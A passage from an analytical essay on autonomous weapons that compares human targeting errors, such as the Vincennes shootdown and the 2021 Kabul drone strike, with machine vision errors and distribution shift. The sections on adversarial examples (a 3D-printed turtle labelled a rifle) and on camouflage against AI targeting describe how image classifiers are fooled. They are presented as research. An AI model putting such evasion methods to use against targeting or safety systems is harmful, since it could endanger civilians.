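Heller and Bo also disagree about what a targeting decision is. Heller argues that the law mostly relies on things an attacker can see, such as a uniform, raised hands or a white flag, and that distinguishing a pickup from a tank is the same task for a machine as for a soldier. He accepts that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns. Bo thinks that distinction and proportionality regularly require judgements about context. If she is right, a weapon could outperform soldiers in every recognition test and still comply with the law less reliably than they do.

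### The points in dispute

If autonomous weapons killed more civilians than soldiers would, Arkin and Heller would oppose using them. The moral disagreement matters most if the weapons would kill fewer. Whether they would is still unsettled, and *Programmed to Obey* (2025), a law review article, calls it an "ongoing debate" and takes no side. The three sides disagree on these questions of fact:

| Question | Machine errors are worse | Count the deaths | Errors cannot be separated |
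|---|---|---|---|
| Will the weapons kill fewer civilians by mistake? | Perhaps on average, but one failure could kill very many | Eventually, in some situations | Claims of superior accuracy are doubtful, and there is no clear human benchmark |
| Can tests predict errors in war? | Not reliably, since conditions change and enemies look for flaws | Imperfectly, but training cannot predict soldiers' errors either | Not reliably, since an accuracy rate depends on the sample |
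| Can anyone tell human errors from machine errors? | Often, by finding out where the flaw is | Not always, but deaths can be counted without doing so | Less and less, as people and machines influence each other |
| Is lawful targeting mainly a matter of recognition? | No, context can decide whether an attack is lawful | Mostly, with exceptions | No, it also needs judgement about context |

They also disagree on moral questions, which no count of deaths could settle:

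| Question | Machine errors are worse | Count the deaths | Errors cannot be separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a wrongful death worse because of the kind of error behind it? | Yes, if the error was shared, opaque or exploitable | No | The kinds are too mixed to be a good basis for blame |
| Should the option with the fewest deaths always win? | No | Yes for Heller, while Simpson and Müller also require a fair distribution of risk | Accuracy alone is too narrow a standard |
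| Is one mass failure worse than the same number of separate deaths? | Some say yes | No, unless it leads to further deaths | Bo does not address this |
| Is it enough if the weapons leave no more deaths unanswered for than soldiers do? | No, if a victim's family loses someone to hold responsible | Yes, for Heller | No, since the existing lack of accountability is not inevitable |

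## How human targeting errors happen, and whether they follow patterns

Scharre's argument assumes that soldiers make separate mistakes for reasons of their own, and the argument from opacity also assumes that soldiers can later explain their mistakes. Official inquiries into two American mistakes provide evidence on both assumptions. In 1988 a warship's crew shot down an airliner they had mistaken for a fighter jet. In 2021 a drone team mistook an aid worker for a bomber and killed him and nine other civilians.

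### A climbing airliner that the crew reported as descending

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by civilian and military aircraft. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot down the Airbus with about 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation. His findings and his superiors' comments make up the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

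Fogarty could compare what the crew remembered with tapes from Aegis, the ship's air-defence computer system. The tapes showed an airliner climbing steadily inside its air corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code throughout. The crew had believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them.

The belief that the airliner was an F-14 probably began with a stray signal. The sailor responsible for identification selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, but his equipment kept querying the area around the airfield after the airliner had flown out of it. Fogarty thought the equipment could have picked up the reply of a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day. The reply contained a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s,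 and the equipment received that code only once. The sailor announced a possible F-14, and another operator attached that label to the aircraft on the ship's large display.

The crew gave Captain Rogers the aircraft's correct altitude until it was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the operator who coordinated information about aircraft began reporting that it was descending, although his own screen showed it climbing. He repeated this at every pause on the circuit and was reportedly yelling by the end. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence passed the reports on without checking the screen in front of him. The large displays Rogers was watching could not show altitude. When he fired, the aircraft was about ten miles away and he had known about it for less than four minutes. In that time, one of his guns had jammed and the ship had heeled over in a sharp turn at 30 knots.

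A navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that stress had led the operator into "scenario fulfilment", the tendency that Arkin hopes robots will avoid. Fogarty accepted that this may have played a major role, but he also considered the simpler possibility that the operator had confused range with altitude on his screen, or had read out only the falling range, which his listeners took for altitude.

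Rogers's superiors disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the misreading by far the most puzzling mistake but doubted that it had determined Rogers's decision. Fogarty found nobody negligent, and Crowe held Iran principally responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. Crist censured the air-defence adviser, but the Secretary of Defense withdrew the censure on Crowe's recommendation.

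Aegis worked as its designers intended, and Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. This gives Arkin some support, but Crowe pointed out that Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type and left that judgement to people. Its altitude readings were right but did not show whether the aircraft was an airliner.

### Eight hours watching a white Corolla

The American team that struck a car in Kabul on 29 August 2021 had watched it for about eight hours, while the crew of the Vincennes had only a few minutes to act. Three days before the Kabul strike, an attack at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. General McKenzie said in a press briefing (transcript in US Central Command, *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command and Pentagon*, 2021) that in the 36 hours before the strike his forces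 had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, some of it conflicting. One recurring detail was that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, would use a white Toyota Corolla.

That morning the Americans had as many as six Reaper drones watching a compound they linked to ISIS-K. At 8:52 a white Corolla arrived, and a man there gave its occupants a bag. The drones followed the car to what turned out to be the office of an aid organisation, where the men unloaded bags and jugs. At about the same time, the team received intelligence that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies somewhere in Kabul. In the afternoon men loaded the car with items the team took for explosives. At 4:51 the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, backed into a yard about three kilometres from the airport, and the team judged that a man who walked up to the car was a fellow attacker. Two minutes later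 a missile hit the car, killing ten civilians, seven of them children.

The team thought only two men were present. It also took a large fireball after the impact as a sign of explosives in the car, but analysts later concluded that the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a public summary of his classified report, attributes the strike to "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and finds no violation of law. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Said explained that the bag looked suspicious because the airport attacker had used a computer bag. He thought the intelligence was probably sound but had been wrongly connected to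 that house and that car. McKenzie had defended the link to the first compound, saying that militants fired rockets from it within a day.

Said reviewed the video and found that signs of a child were visible two minutes before the strike. He also found that the support teams operating the drones could offer the strike team extra context only through secure chat. The public accounts do not make clear whether anyone tried to warn the strike team.

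Human Rights Watch (2021) criticised the government for keeping the full report secret and holding nobody accountable. It also disputed the legal finding, saying press reports gave compelling evidence that the strike team had not taken all feasible steps to avoid harming civilians. Said warned against generalising to other drone strikes from a "very unique" case, but Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that the case raises questions about the whole programme's methods.

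### How a belief changes what the evidence seems to show

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for information that supports an existing belief and to interpret what one finds as support for it. It can work through a series of small overestimates and does not require dishonesty or even carelessness.

Suppose there is one chance in 20 that a driver is planning an attack. The people watching him see five things, such as a man handing him a bag, each of which is only 1.2 times as likely if he is an attacker as if he is innocent. If they weigh this evidence correctly, the chance rises to about 12%. But if they already suspect him and treat each observation as three times as likely from an attacker, they will put it at about 93%. None of the five judgements looks absurd, and watching for longer makes the problem worse if it only supplies more ordinary behaviour to misread. This may be why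 eight hours of watching Ahmadi did not prevent the mistake. McKenzie told reporters that the strike was not rushed, but also that his forces had no time to study normal life in Kabul. Without that knowledge, the team had little basis for judging how often innocent people there behaved as Ahmadi did.

Suspicion can also lead people to discount evidence against it. Flight 655 transmitted a civilian code and flew inside a civilian corridor. Crowe noted that an attacker could do both as a disguise. He was right that enemies disguise themselves, and Iranian fighters had threatened American forces in April 1988 without transmitting any code. But if a civilian code could be a disguise and no code could be concealment, an airliner could transmit little to clear itself. Rogers counted it against the aircraft that it was flying three or four miles from the centre of its 20-mile-wide corridor.

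These explanations call for caution because investigators who know that the driver was innocent will easily see bias in the judgement that he was not. To measure the bias properly, they would also need the cases in which a team made similar inferences and was right.

### Patterns in the Pentagon's files

Two inquiries are too few to show how common such mistakes are. Azmat Khan's *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021), a New York Times investigation, covers many more cases. The newspaper used freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits to obtain 1,311 of at least 2,866 military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, meaning that the strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. Reporters visited the sites of 60 of these credible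 cases and about three dozen others.

Khan found confirmation bias repeatedly. Observers mistook rescuers hurrying towards a bombed building for Islamic State fighters. They thought men on motorcycles were riding "in formation", which the military treated as a sign of an imminent attack, when the men were just riding. In Ramadi in 2015, American forces bombed a building after watching a man drag a child, described as an "unknown heavy object", into it. Observers also repeatedly made mistakes because they did not know how people lived, as when they reported no civilians present while families were sleeping through the day during Ramadan.

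In more than half of the credible cases in the files, one or two civilians died because they entered the target area after the weapon had been fired, not because anyone had mistaken them for fighters. Those deaths also follow a pattern, and Khan thinks that a wider camera view or more drones could have prevented many of them. The files are the military's judgements of its own strikes. Its investigators interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases, and the command that had approved a strike often assessed it as well. The reporters found hundreds of deaths that the military had not counted. The documents are therefore good evidence that certain mistakes recur, but a poor basis for estimating how often soldiers make them.

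Trabucco and Heller cite an estimate that misidentification caused nearly half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. It comes from a 2018 study of autonomous weapons by Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser. Trabucco and Heller do not give the number of incidents behind it or the years it covers. The estimate is a share of casualties, so it could be high because misidentification was frequent or because a few such strikes killed many people. It also cannot show how many misidentifications had the same cause. Lewis also worked on a military study of civilian deaths in 2018, but he told Khan that almost all his findings had been cut from the report.

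Trabucco and Heller describe one of Lewis's cases, in which several ordinary assumptions combined to produce an error. American soldiers in Afghanistan saw a group cutting grass in an area where fighters had attacked Americans before. They mistook the group for men because none of them wore a headscarf, and they mistook the sickles for guns. The group were women and girls, who had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one and wounded four, all between six and seventeen years old.

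Laboratory research suggests that some human targeting errors are predictable. According to studies that Trabucco and Heller cite, people holding a gun are more likely to see a gun in someone else's hands, and soldiers who expect to meet the enemy are more likely to identify an unknown vehicle as hostile. An army creates both conditions for all the soldiers it arms and sends to look for the enemy. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 armoured vehicles that American forces lost.

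### One source, many mistakes

Armed forces also give their members the same rules, warnings and categories. In May 1987, Iraq mistakenly attacked and hit the frigate USS Stark. The United States then revised its rules of engagement, the instructions on when forces may fire, and stressed to commanders in the Gulf that they need not wait for an enemy to shoot first. This resembled lowering a classifier's threshold on every ship under the rules at once.

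The US Department of Defense's 1988 report describes two similar cases. In April 1988 the USS Wainwright fired on an Iranian fighter that ignored repeated warnings and kept approaching. The fighter was hostile as far as anyone knew. In July Flight 655 also flew towards American ships without answering warnings, probably because its pilot was busy with take-off and not listening to the emergency frequency. The same signs suggested a fighter both times, but in July they were wrong. Fogarty recommended no change to the rules, but he did want clearer radio warnings, more information for ships about civilian flights, and exercises in which some incoming aircraft behaved like airliners.

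The crew's expectations also came partly from outside the ship. American commanders had warned their forces in the Gulf about Iranian F-14s at Bandar Abbas and a possible attack around the 4 July holiday. The warnings were reasonable, but they gave many crews the same reason to expect a fighter. In Kabul, six drones could film the car, but the people interpreting the footage started from the same lead. If the link between the intelligence and the car was wrong, more cameras would not necessarily expose the error.

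Mistakes can also pass up the chain of command through shared intelligence. In his first public account of the Vincennes incident, Crowe said the airliner was diving at more than 500 miles an hour, outside its normal corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty's findings contradicted him on each point. Senior officers also publicly defended the Kabul strike until their own investigation changed their minds. When reviewers begin with the account of the people who fired, they are less likely to notice what those people missed.

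An organisation can correct such mistakes if it studies them together. Khan found that documented efforts to identify root causes were rare, and military officials admitted that they had not analysed the casualty assessments as a whole. Lewis gives another reason why better equipment may not reduce the harm. He told Khan that the military uses precise weapons to carry out attacks that were not possible before, including in city streets, rather than to lower the risk to civilians.

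### What remains different about soldiers

This evidence undermines the claim that human errors are isolated, but it is weaker evidence against Scharre's narrower claim that thousands of soldiers will almost never make the same mistake at the same time. The mistakes in Khan's files recur over several years, in different places, and in decisions by different people. A shared rule makes an error more likely for everyone who follows it, but people, unlike copies of a classifier, still apply the rule differently.

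The USS Sides, another American ship about 18 miles away, also tracked Flight 655 that morning. Its captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat, partly because its course would not bring it close to his ship and partly because he doubted that an F-14 could do much damage to a ship. Two of his crew thought it was an airliner carrying pilgrims. People in the same navy, tracking the same aircraft under much the same warnings, could therefore reach different conclusions. This does not show that the crew of the Sides had better judgement, because their ship was not in the gunfight and the aircraft was not heading towards it.

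There was doubt aboard the Vincennes as well. One officer jumped up and told Rogers that the aircraft was possibly commercial, and Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgement. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off for about a minute, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. An autonomous weapon could also have a rule to wait when the evidence conflicts, but somebody would have to anticipate the conflict and write the rule or train the system to recognise it. The officer's warning changed nothing, and neither did the correct judgement aboard the Sides. Differences in human judgement protect civilians only if a dissenting view reaches the person who decides, in time and with enough weight to change the decision. Soldiers can also refuse an order to fire, but a soldier who sincerely believes that a car contains a bomb has no reason to refuse.

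The ability to give reasons is also less reliable than it looks. Several members of the Vincennes crew remembered the airliner at between 7,000 and 8,000 feet when the ship launched its missiles, but it was at nearly 13,000 feet. One of them remembered a height of 7,800 feet, which Fogarty worked out was the airliner's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile struck. One operator placed it at that height when it was still ten miles away, and told investigators he had not been able to get this out of his mind. He was apparently sincere, and without the tapes investigators might have believed him.

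A soldier's account can still reveal things that no recording would, such as what he feared, whom he trusted and what he had been told to expect. The air-defence adviser on the Vincennes explained that he had relied on people he had worked with and knew to be reliable. Others can assess that reason and, if necessary, train against it. But investigators have to check such an account like any other evidence, because a plausible reason can be wrong. After a classifier's mistake, engineers can rerun the model on the same image and vary the image to see what changes the label. Investigators could not recreate the situation on the Vincennes, with the crew's same fears, to test whether they would have fired on a plane they knew was climbing.

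## Machine misidentifications that no human would make

The crew of the Vincennes mistook an airliner for a fighter, and the team in Kabul mistook an aid worker's cargo for explosives. An investigator can see how both mistakes happened, because an airliner is an aircraft and a jug can hold explosives. Critics of autonomous weapons say that trained classifiers also confuse things that have nothing in common that a person would notice. Classifiers do make such mistakes, but recent experiments suggest that machine errors are less strange than the best-known examples imply, and it is not obvious why their strangeness should matter morally.

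### What a classifier learns to rely on

A model is trained only to match the developers' labels, so it may come to rely on any feature that goes with a label in the training pictures. Engineers call such a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in those pictures but is not what makes the label correct.

Suppose that 95% of the military trucks in a set of pictures are forest green and 95% of the civilian trucks are some other colour. A model that relied on colour alone would label 95% of them correctly, but it would mistake a farmer's green lorry for a military truck. It would also score 95% on test pictures from the same set, so the usual test would not expose the shortcut.

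Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at the Military Academy of Belgium, told RFE/RL that training teaches machines to associate colours, patterns and textures with labels. Obvious cues in Ukraine would be forest-green paint and the "Z" symbol of the Russian invasion. Soldiers use these cues too, but they can usually recognise an army truck without them.

Neural networks also tend to rely on the simplest features that predict the label, which researchers call simplicity bias. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, name it as one explanation for lopsided mistakes, such as labelling many breeds of dog as Labradors, or confusing zebras with barcodes in one direction only. Zebras and barcodes both have stripes, so even this error has a reason, though few people would predict it.

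Training on a wider range of pictures can remove some shortcuts, but armies do not want a detector that generalises freely. De Cubber said that anyone who trains an algorithm on military buses would not want it to label school buses as military. A detector that generalises too little misses an army truck in unusual paint, while one that generalises too much may lead to an attack on a school bus.

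### A turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle

An adversarial input is an object or signal designed to make a model err, often in a way that people would not notice. An image classifier in effect divides all possible images into regions by label. The borders between regions separate the training images well, but elsewhere they may fall between images that look the same to a person. A picture of a turtle may be so close to the border with "rifle" that a small alteration would move it across without visibly changing the animal. Someone who knows the model can search for such an alteration.

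Early adversarial images usually stopped fooling classifiers when the camera moved or the light changed, which suggested that they posed little danger outside the laboratory. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) overcame this limitation in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They 3D-printed a turtle with a subtly altered surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. A standard image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and recognised a turtle in two. The classifier consistently recognised an unaltered copy. A baseball altered in the same way was labelled "espresso" in 59 of 100 photographs.

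The team had picked the labels "rifle" and "espresso" at random. The turtle did not need to resemble a rifle at all, and the team could apparently have aimed for many other labels. In simulations with ten objects and 20 random labels for each, the altered objects received the intended label from 83% of viewpoints on average, though some combinations of object and label worked much less well.

The experiment proved that such objects can exist, but it is weak evidence of how often they would fool a weapon in 2026. The classifier, InceptionV3, labelled only 78% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and the team had full access to it. An enemy would often lack access to the drone's model, though an alteration that fools one model sometimes fools another. The enemy might also recover the model from a wreck, much as investigators read the target categories of the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia.

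### Tyres, stripes and inflatable tanks

In August 2023 satellite images showed Russian Tu-95 bombers at the Engels air base with car tyres on their wings and fuselages. The following year Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, called this a "classic unclassified example" of concealment from AI targeting and said that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying an aircraft with tyres on its wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats her remark as confirmation that Russia wanted to confuse missiles that compare camera images with stored ones.

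Moore was describing how models behave, and cited no missile that had missed. When the tyres first appeared, The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* cautioned that outsiders did not know how well they worked, and that Russia might also have wanted to break up the aircraft's heat signature. The tyres are therefore good evidence that an army thought image recognition worth defeating, but weaker evidence that the tyres worked.

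More recently Russian forces have painted trucks with bold black-and-white stripes, after Ukraine stepped up drone attacks on supply routes as far as 200 kilometres behind the front. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the trucks no longer look like the images used to train the classifier. He expects any one pattern to work only briefly, because developers can retrain the model on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, and the Russians can then repaint the trucks. Trucks with a swirling pattern have already appeared. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation initiative, said that Ukraine was adapting too, but declined to give details. It also said that a human always authorises the strikes, which matters because, as Humphreys pointed out, a person can easily recognise a truck despite the paint.

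Tyres and stripes produce false negatives, whereas the turtle was a false positive, the more dangerous error for civilians. But false negatives can lead to false positives. A deployer whose drones keep missing striped trucks may lower the threshold for attack, or retrain the model to treat bold stripes as evidence of a military truck. Civilian vehicles use the same roads, so a delivery van with a striped advertisement on its side would then be in more danger. RFE/RL reports no such case, but deployers have a clear incentive to make these changes.

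In war, soldiers can be deceived as well as machines. During the Second World War, an American unit used inflatable tanks to mislead German observers about where armoured forces were. Russia has painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases, apparently to lure missiles onto bare concrete. An inflatable tank can fool both a soldier and a classifier because it looks like a tank. Soldiers who know that the enemy uses inflatable tanks can check for missing tracks in the mud. Tyres placed on a bomber are different because they do not make it look like anything else to a person. Errors caused by such irrelevant changes may be unique to machines.

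### Whether two observers fail on the same pictures

The turtle and the bombers are memorable partly because they are extreme. Finding out how unusual machine errors are in general requires a measure that also covers ordinary errors. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) provides one called error consistency, which tests whether two observers, human or machine, get the same pictures wrong more often than expected by chance.

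Both observers label the same pictures, and researchers record only whether each answer is right. The observed overlap, c_obs, is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong. Some overlap would occur by luck. If the observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the expected overlap is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ, is the overlap beyond luck as a share of the most there could be:

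κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose two sentries each identify 80% of vehicles correctly. By chance alone, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of vehicles. If they agree in this way on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same vehicles, 0 means their errors overlap no more than chance predicts, and a negative value means each tends to succeed where the other fails.

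Geirhos and his co-authors compared people with sixteen convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s. The pictures included ordinary photographs, line drawings, silhouettes and "cue conflict" pictures, which combine the shape of one thing with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. In the tests with altered pictures, people saw each one for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. On the cue conflict pictures, κ, which measures how far two classifiers agree beyond chance in which pictures they get right or wrong, averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and the widely used network ResNet-50. Newer and more accurate networks were no more consistent with people than one from 2012. The gap was narrower for silhouettes.

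The networks also resembled each other more closely than people resembled each other. On the cue conflict pictures, κ between ResNet-50 and a network designed to imitate the primate brain was 0.711. This is evidence against the hope that different models will make different mistakes.

Unequal accuracy limits how high κ can go. If a person is right 95% of the time and a machine 75%, they cannot agree on more than 80% of the pictures, and κ cannot exceed about 0.27 even if the machine fails on every picture that defeats the person. Some of the gap between people and weak networks may therefore reflect how often the networks failed. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) examined this problem and reanalysed a later experiment with 52 models, adding margins of error that the original lacked. People still agreed with one another more than with the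 models, and the researchers conclude that the gap is probably real. But many of the differences between models were too small to distinguish from noise, so claims that one model's errors are more human than another's are often unfounded.

The other weakness is that κ ignores which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person mistakes a tractor for a tank and a machine mistakes it for a hippopotamus, κ rises because both are wrong.

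### What the newest comparisons found

For years people recognised distorted pictures better than machines did. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, suspected that newer models did well on the old tests because their enormous web-collected training sets already contained blurred and noisy pictures. They invented six artificial distortions that such sets were unlikely to include, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of smaller unrelated ones, and had 19 people and 58 models classify the distorted pictures. The best models matched or beat the best human observers, so the old generalisation that machines fail badly on strange pictures no longer holds, at least for the best models.

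A model can become more accurate without its remaining errors becoming more like human ones. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, sorted distortions by how difficult people found them and compared people with models at each level of difficulty. They used κ and "misclassification agreement", which measures how often two observers who are both wrong choose the same wrong label.

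When the distortion was mild, several models agreed with people on misclassifications almost as much as people agreed with each other, so some pictures contain features that mislead both. Vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, erred most like people across the range of distortion. But one person's errors on distorted pictures still predicted another person's errors better than they predicted any model's. People's accuracy declined steadily as pictures got worse, while models' accuracy held up under some distortions and collapsed under others. Under heavy blur and noise, the convolutional networks' misclassification agreement with people (κ) fell almost to zero. The vision-language models in the study, versions of CLIP and BLIP, are several years old, and newer ones may have closed more of the gap.

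Caglar, Mediano and Lin studied the direction of mistakes, using about 83,000 human judgements of pictures in 16 categories, altered in twelve ways. They counted a pair of categories as lopsided if observers mistook one for the other more often than the reverse. Among people, 71% of pairs were lopsided, but only slightly. Among the networks, 54% were, and the imbalance in those pairs was more than three times as large. People spread their confusions thinly over many categories, whereas the networks tended to give many different things the same few labels.

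Some of these networks were about as accurate as people, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. Training on distorted pictures reduced the total imbalance to the human level, but the imbalance was not spread as it is in people. Fifteen more modern models also showed more imbalance than people.

None of these experiments used military pictures, but the result suggests a reason to check which label a weapon defaults to when the picture is poor. If smoke makes it label many kinds of vehicle "no target", it will hold its fire, but if smoke makes it label them "armoured vehicle", it will attack tractors, vans and ambulances on the same afternoon. A soldier with the same overall error rate would probably make a wider variety of mistakes.

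The most recent systems make fewer gross mistakes. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) examined models that describe whole scenes and counted how often they missed, misidentified or invented objects, or misunderstood what was happening. Multimodal models, large systems that handle both text and images, made fewer errors of every type than earlier models. One type remained significant, and it suggests that these models sometimes rely on different parts of a picture than people do. Their answers have thus come to resemble people's faster than the visual evidence they use has. The drones in this debate carry cheap computers that may not be able to run models of this size, so their errors may look more like those of the older networks.

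### Whether people can anticipate the machine's label

The case for strangeness also assumes that people cannot predict how a machine will label a misleading picture. The psychologists Zhou and Firestone tested this in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. In eight experiments, they showed people images designed to fool machines, including some that looked like television static, similar to those Scharre cites as evidence that machine errors are alien. When asked how a machine would label the images, people reliably agreed with the machine's actual answer. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people and machines can associate some of the same features with a label, and that human intuition might help defend against such images.

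Other researchers repeated the comparison under stricter conditions. According to *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and between images. Participants seemed to be guessing from superficial features, such as colour, and from the short list of possible answers. Someone asked whether a yellow smear is a "banana" or a "submarine" will often pick "banana", as the machine did, without seeing one. When the researchers controlled for these factors, agreement fell almost to chance. It stayed low even for images that several networks had confidently given the same label.

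Evidence from a different kind of image supports Zhou and Firestone's broader conclusion. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that people's judgements are influenced by changes to photographs so slight that a viewer might dismiss them as flaws in the image. Such changes can make a machine confidently label an elephant a clock. But the influence on people falls well short of a mistake, because a person who leans slightly towards "clock" will still say that the picture shows an elephant.

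Together these studies make it likely that machine vision has something in common with human vision, but they are less useful to a commander. Zhou and Firestone's participants were looking at the misleading image and knew that it was misleading. A commander who sends a drone over a valley has to predict which of the thousands of objects there it will mistake for targets, before anyone has seen them.

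### Whether strangeness matters in itself

The philosophers Rathkopf and Heinrichs, writing mainly about medicine in *Trustworthy AI*, define a strange error by two conditions. People either cannot notice the change in the input that causes it or think the change irrelevant, and anyone who knew the truth would find the resulting label radically wrong. The tyres on the bombers meet the first condition because, although easy to see, they have no bearing on whether something is an aircraft. Strange errors can also occur without an enemy causing them, as shown by ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that researchers selected because they cause classifiers to make radical mistakes.

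Rathkopf and Heinrichs use a thought experiment from the philosopher Paul Humphreys to show why strange errors might matter. Roger identifies pictures of cubes almost perfectly, but on rare occasions he calls a cube a hippopotamus. Most people would trust Roger less after that, despite his excellent score. Rathkopf and Heinrichs apply the point to a medical AI that is right in 990 cases out of 1,000 and an oncologist who is right in 950. They argue that the AI's better score does not by itself make its verdict better justified, because one must also consider what its errors are like. People can skip this step with a human expert, since they make the same sorts of mistakes themselves and know roughly how bad those mistakes get.

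This argument concerns how far to rely on a label, not whether a strange error wrongs its victim more, so Heller could accept it. Counting deaths also accounts for how bad errors can get, because it separates errors that a count of wrong labels treats alike. Mistaking a tank for an armoured personnel carrier harms no civilian, but mistaking an ambulance for a tank may kill several.

If the strangeness of a machine's mistakes matters, it is probably because it affects how people supervise the weapon. Strangeness makes it easier to check the weapon's targets at the time but harder to decide beforehand where it may go. A commander can keep a weapon that confuses tractors with tanks away from farmland, but cannot plan around confusions that nobody can predict.

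A person who checks each target, by contrast, benefits if the machine's errors are strange, because anyone who looks at the turtle sees a turtle. Klein and his co-authors show that when two observers are equally accurate, κ equals the probability that one copies the other's answer rather than judging independently. Suppose a person and a machine each misidentify 10% of vehicles. With Geirhos's figures for the cue conflict pictures, a person checking another person would leave about 4% of vehicles misidentified by both, while a person checking the machine would leave about 1.6%. The figures come from laboratory pictures and an old network, so only the direction of the difference should carry over. The checker must also have enough time and independence to disagree, which the Israeli personnel who reviewed Lavender's targets did not obviously have.

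As models' mistakes become more like people's, commanders will foresee them more easily, but human checkers will catch fewer of them. Strange errors are therefore most dangerous in weapons that nobody supervises during the attack.

Strange mistakes may be objectionable for one further reason, apart from supervision. Civilians protect themselves by anticipating soldiers' mistakes. They slow down at checkpoints, keep their hands visible and leave anything that looks like a weapon at home. They cannot do the same against a classifier whose mistakes they cannot predict. This may lead to more deaths, which should be included in the death toll. But even if the number of deaths were the same, civilians would have lost a chance to protect themselves, and a person could reasonably regard that as a separate wrong. The objection has limits because human mistakes can be unpredictable too. Zemari Ahmadi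 could not have guessed that driving a white Corolla would put him under suspicion.

Paul Humphreys suggested a remedy, which Rathkopf and Heinrichs discuss as a rule for deployment. Experts would agree on how dissimilar categories are, and nobody would use a model that confused categories more dissimilar than a fixed limit. Rathkopf and Heinrichs see difficulties with this rule because testing can show only that no error has exceeded the limit so far, and because the rule would probably exclude some accurate but occasionally strange models in favour of less accurate ones that are never strange.

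A preference for predictable errors could mean choosing a weapon that wrongly attacks 20 vehicles in 1,000, all of them tractors and lorries, over one that wrongly attacks ten of no predictable kind. Where a person checks every target, the second weapon is better because it makes fewer mistakes and they are easier to spot. Where nobody checks, a commander could still prefer the first if it could be kept away from tractors and lorries, which would prevent most of its mistakes.

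## Weapons used in places their training data did not cover

A commander who knows that a weapon confuses tractors with tanks can keep it away from farmland, but this works only while the weapon makes the same mistakes it made in tests. Its error rates may change when the army moves it to another country, or when snow falls where it is already deployed. Engineers call the cause distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use.

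Distribution shift is central to *Known Unknowns*, the UNIDIR report on data problems in autonomous weapons. Holland Michel writes there that an autonomous system will perform as intended only if the data it collects are complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data its developers used. Smoke can make the data incomplete, and a false position signal can make them inaccurate. The data can be misaligned even if the sensor works perfectly and no enemy interferes.

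Only some of these failures show up before a war. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an account of the report, describes a 2020 presentation in which a military sensor company boasted that its software could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the same demonstration, the software marked a walking person and a tree as identical targets. Soldiers who know about that error can watch for it. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of radiators for people for the first time during combat, they have no reason to doubt it until the shooting is over.

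### What can change

The same kind of object can look different in use than it did in the training data. Snow hides a tank's colours and edges, and a drone directly overhead films the tank's roof when the training pictures showed its side.

The mix of vehicles can differ from the training data even when each kind of vehicle looks the same. A front-line road with hardly any civilians may be full of returning families a month later.

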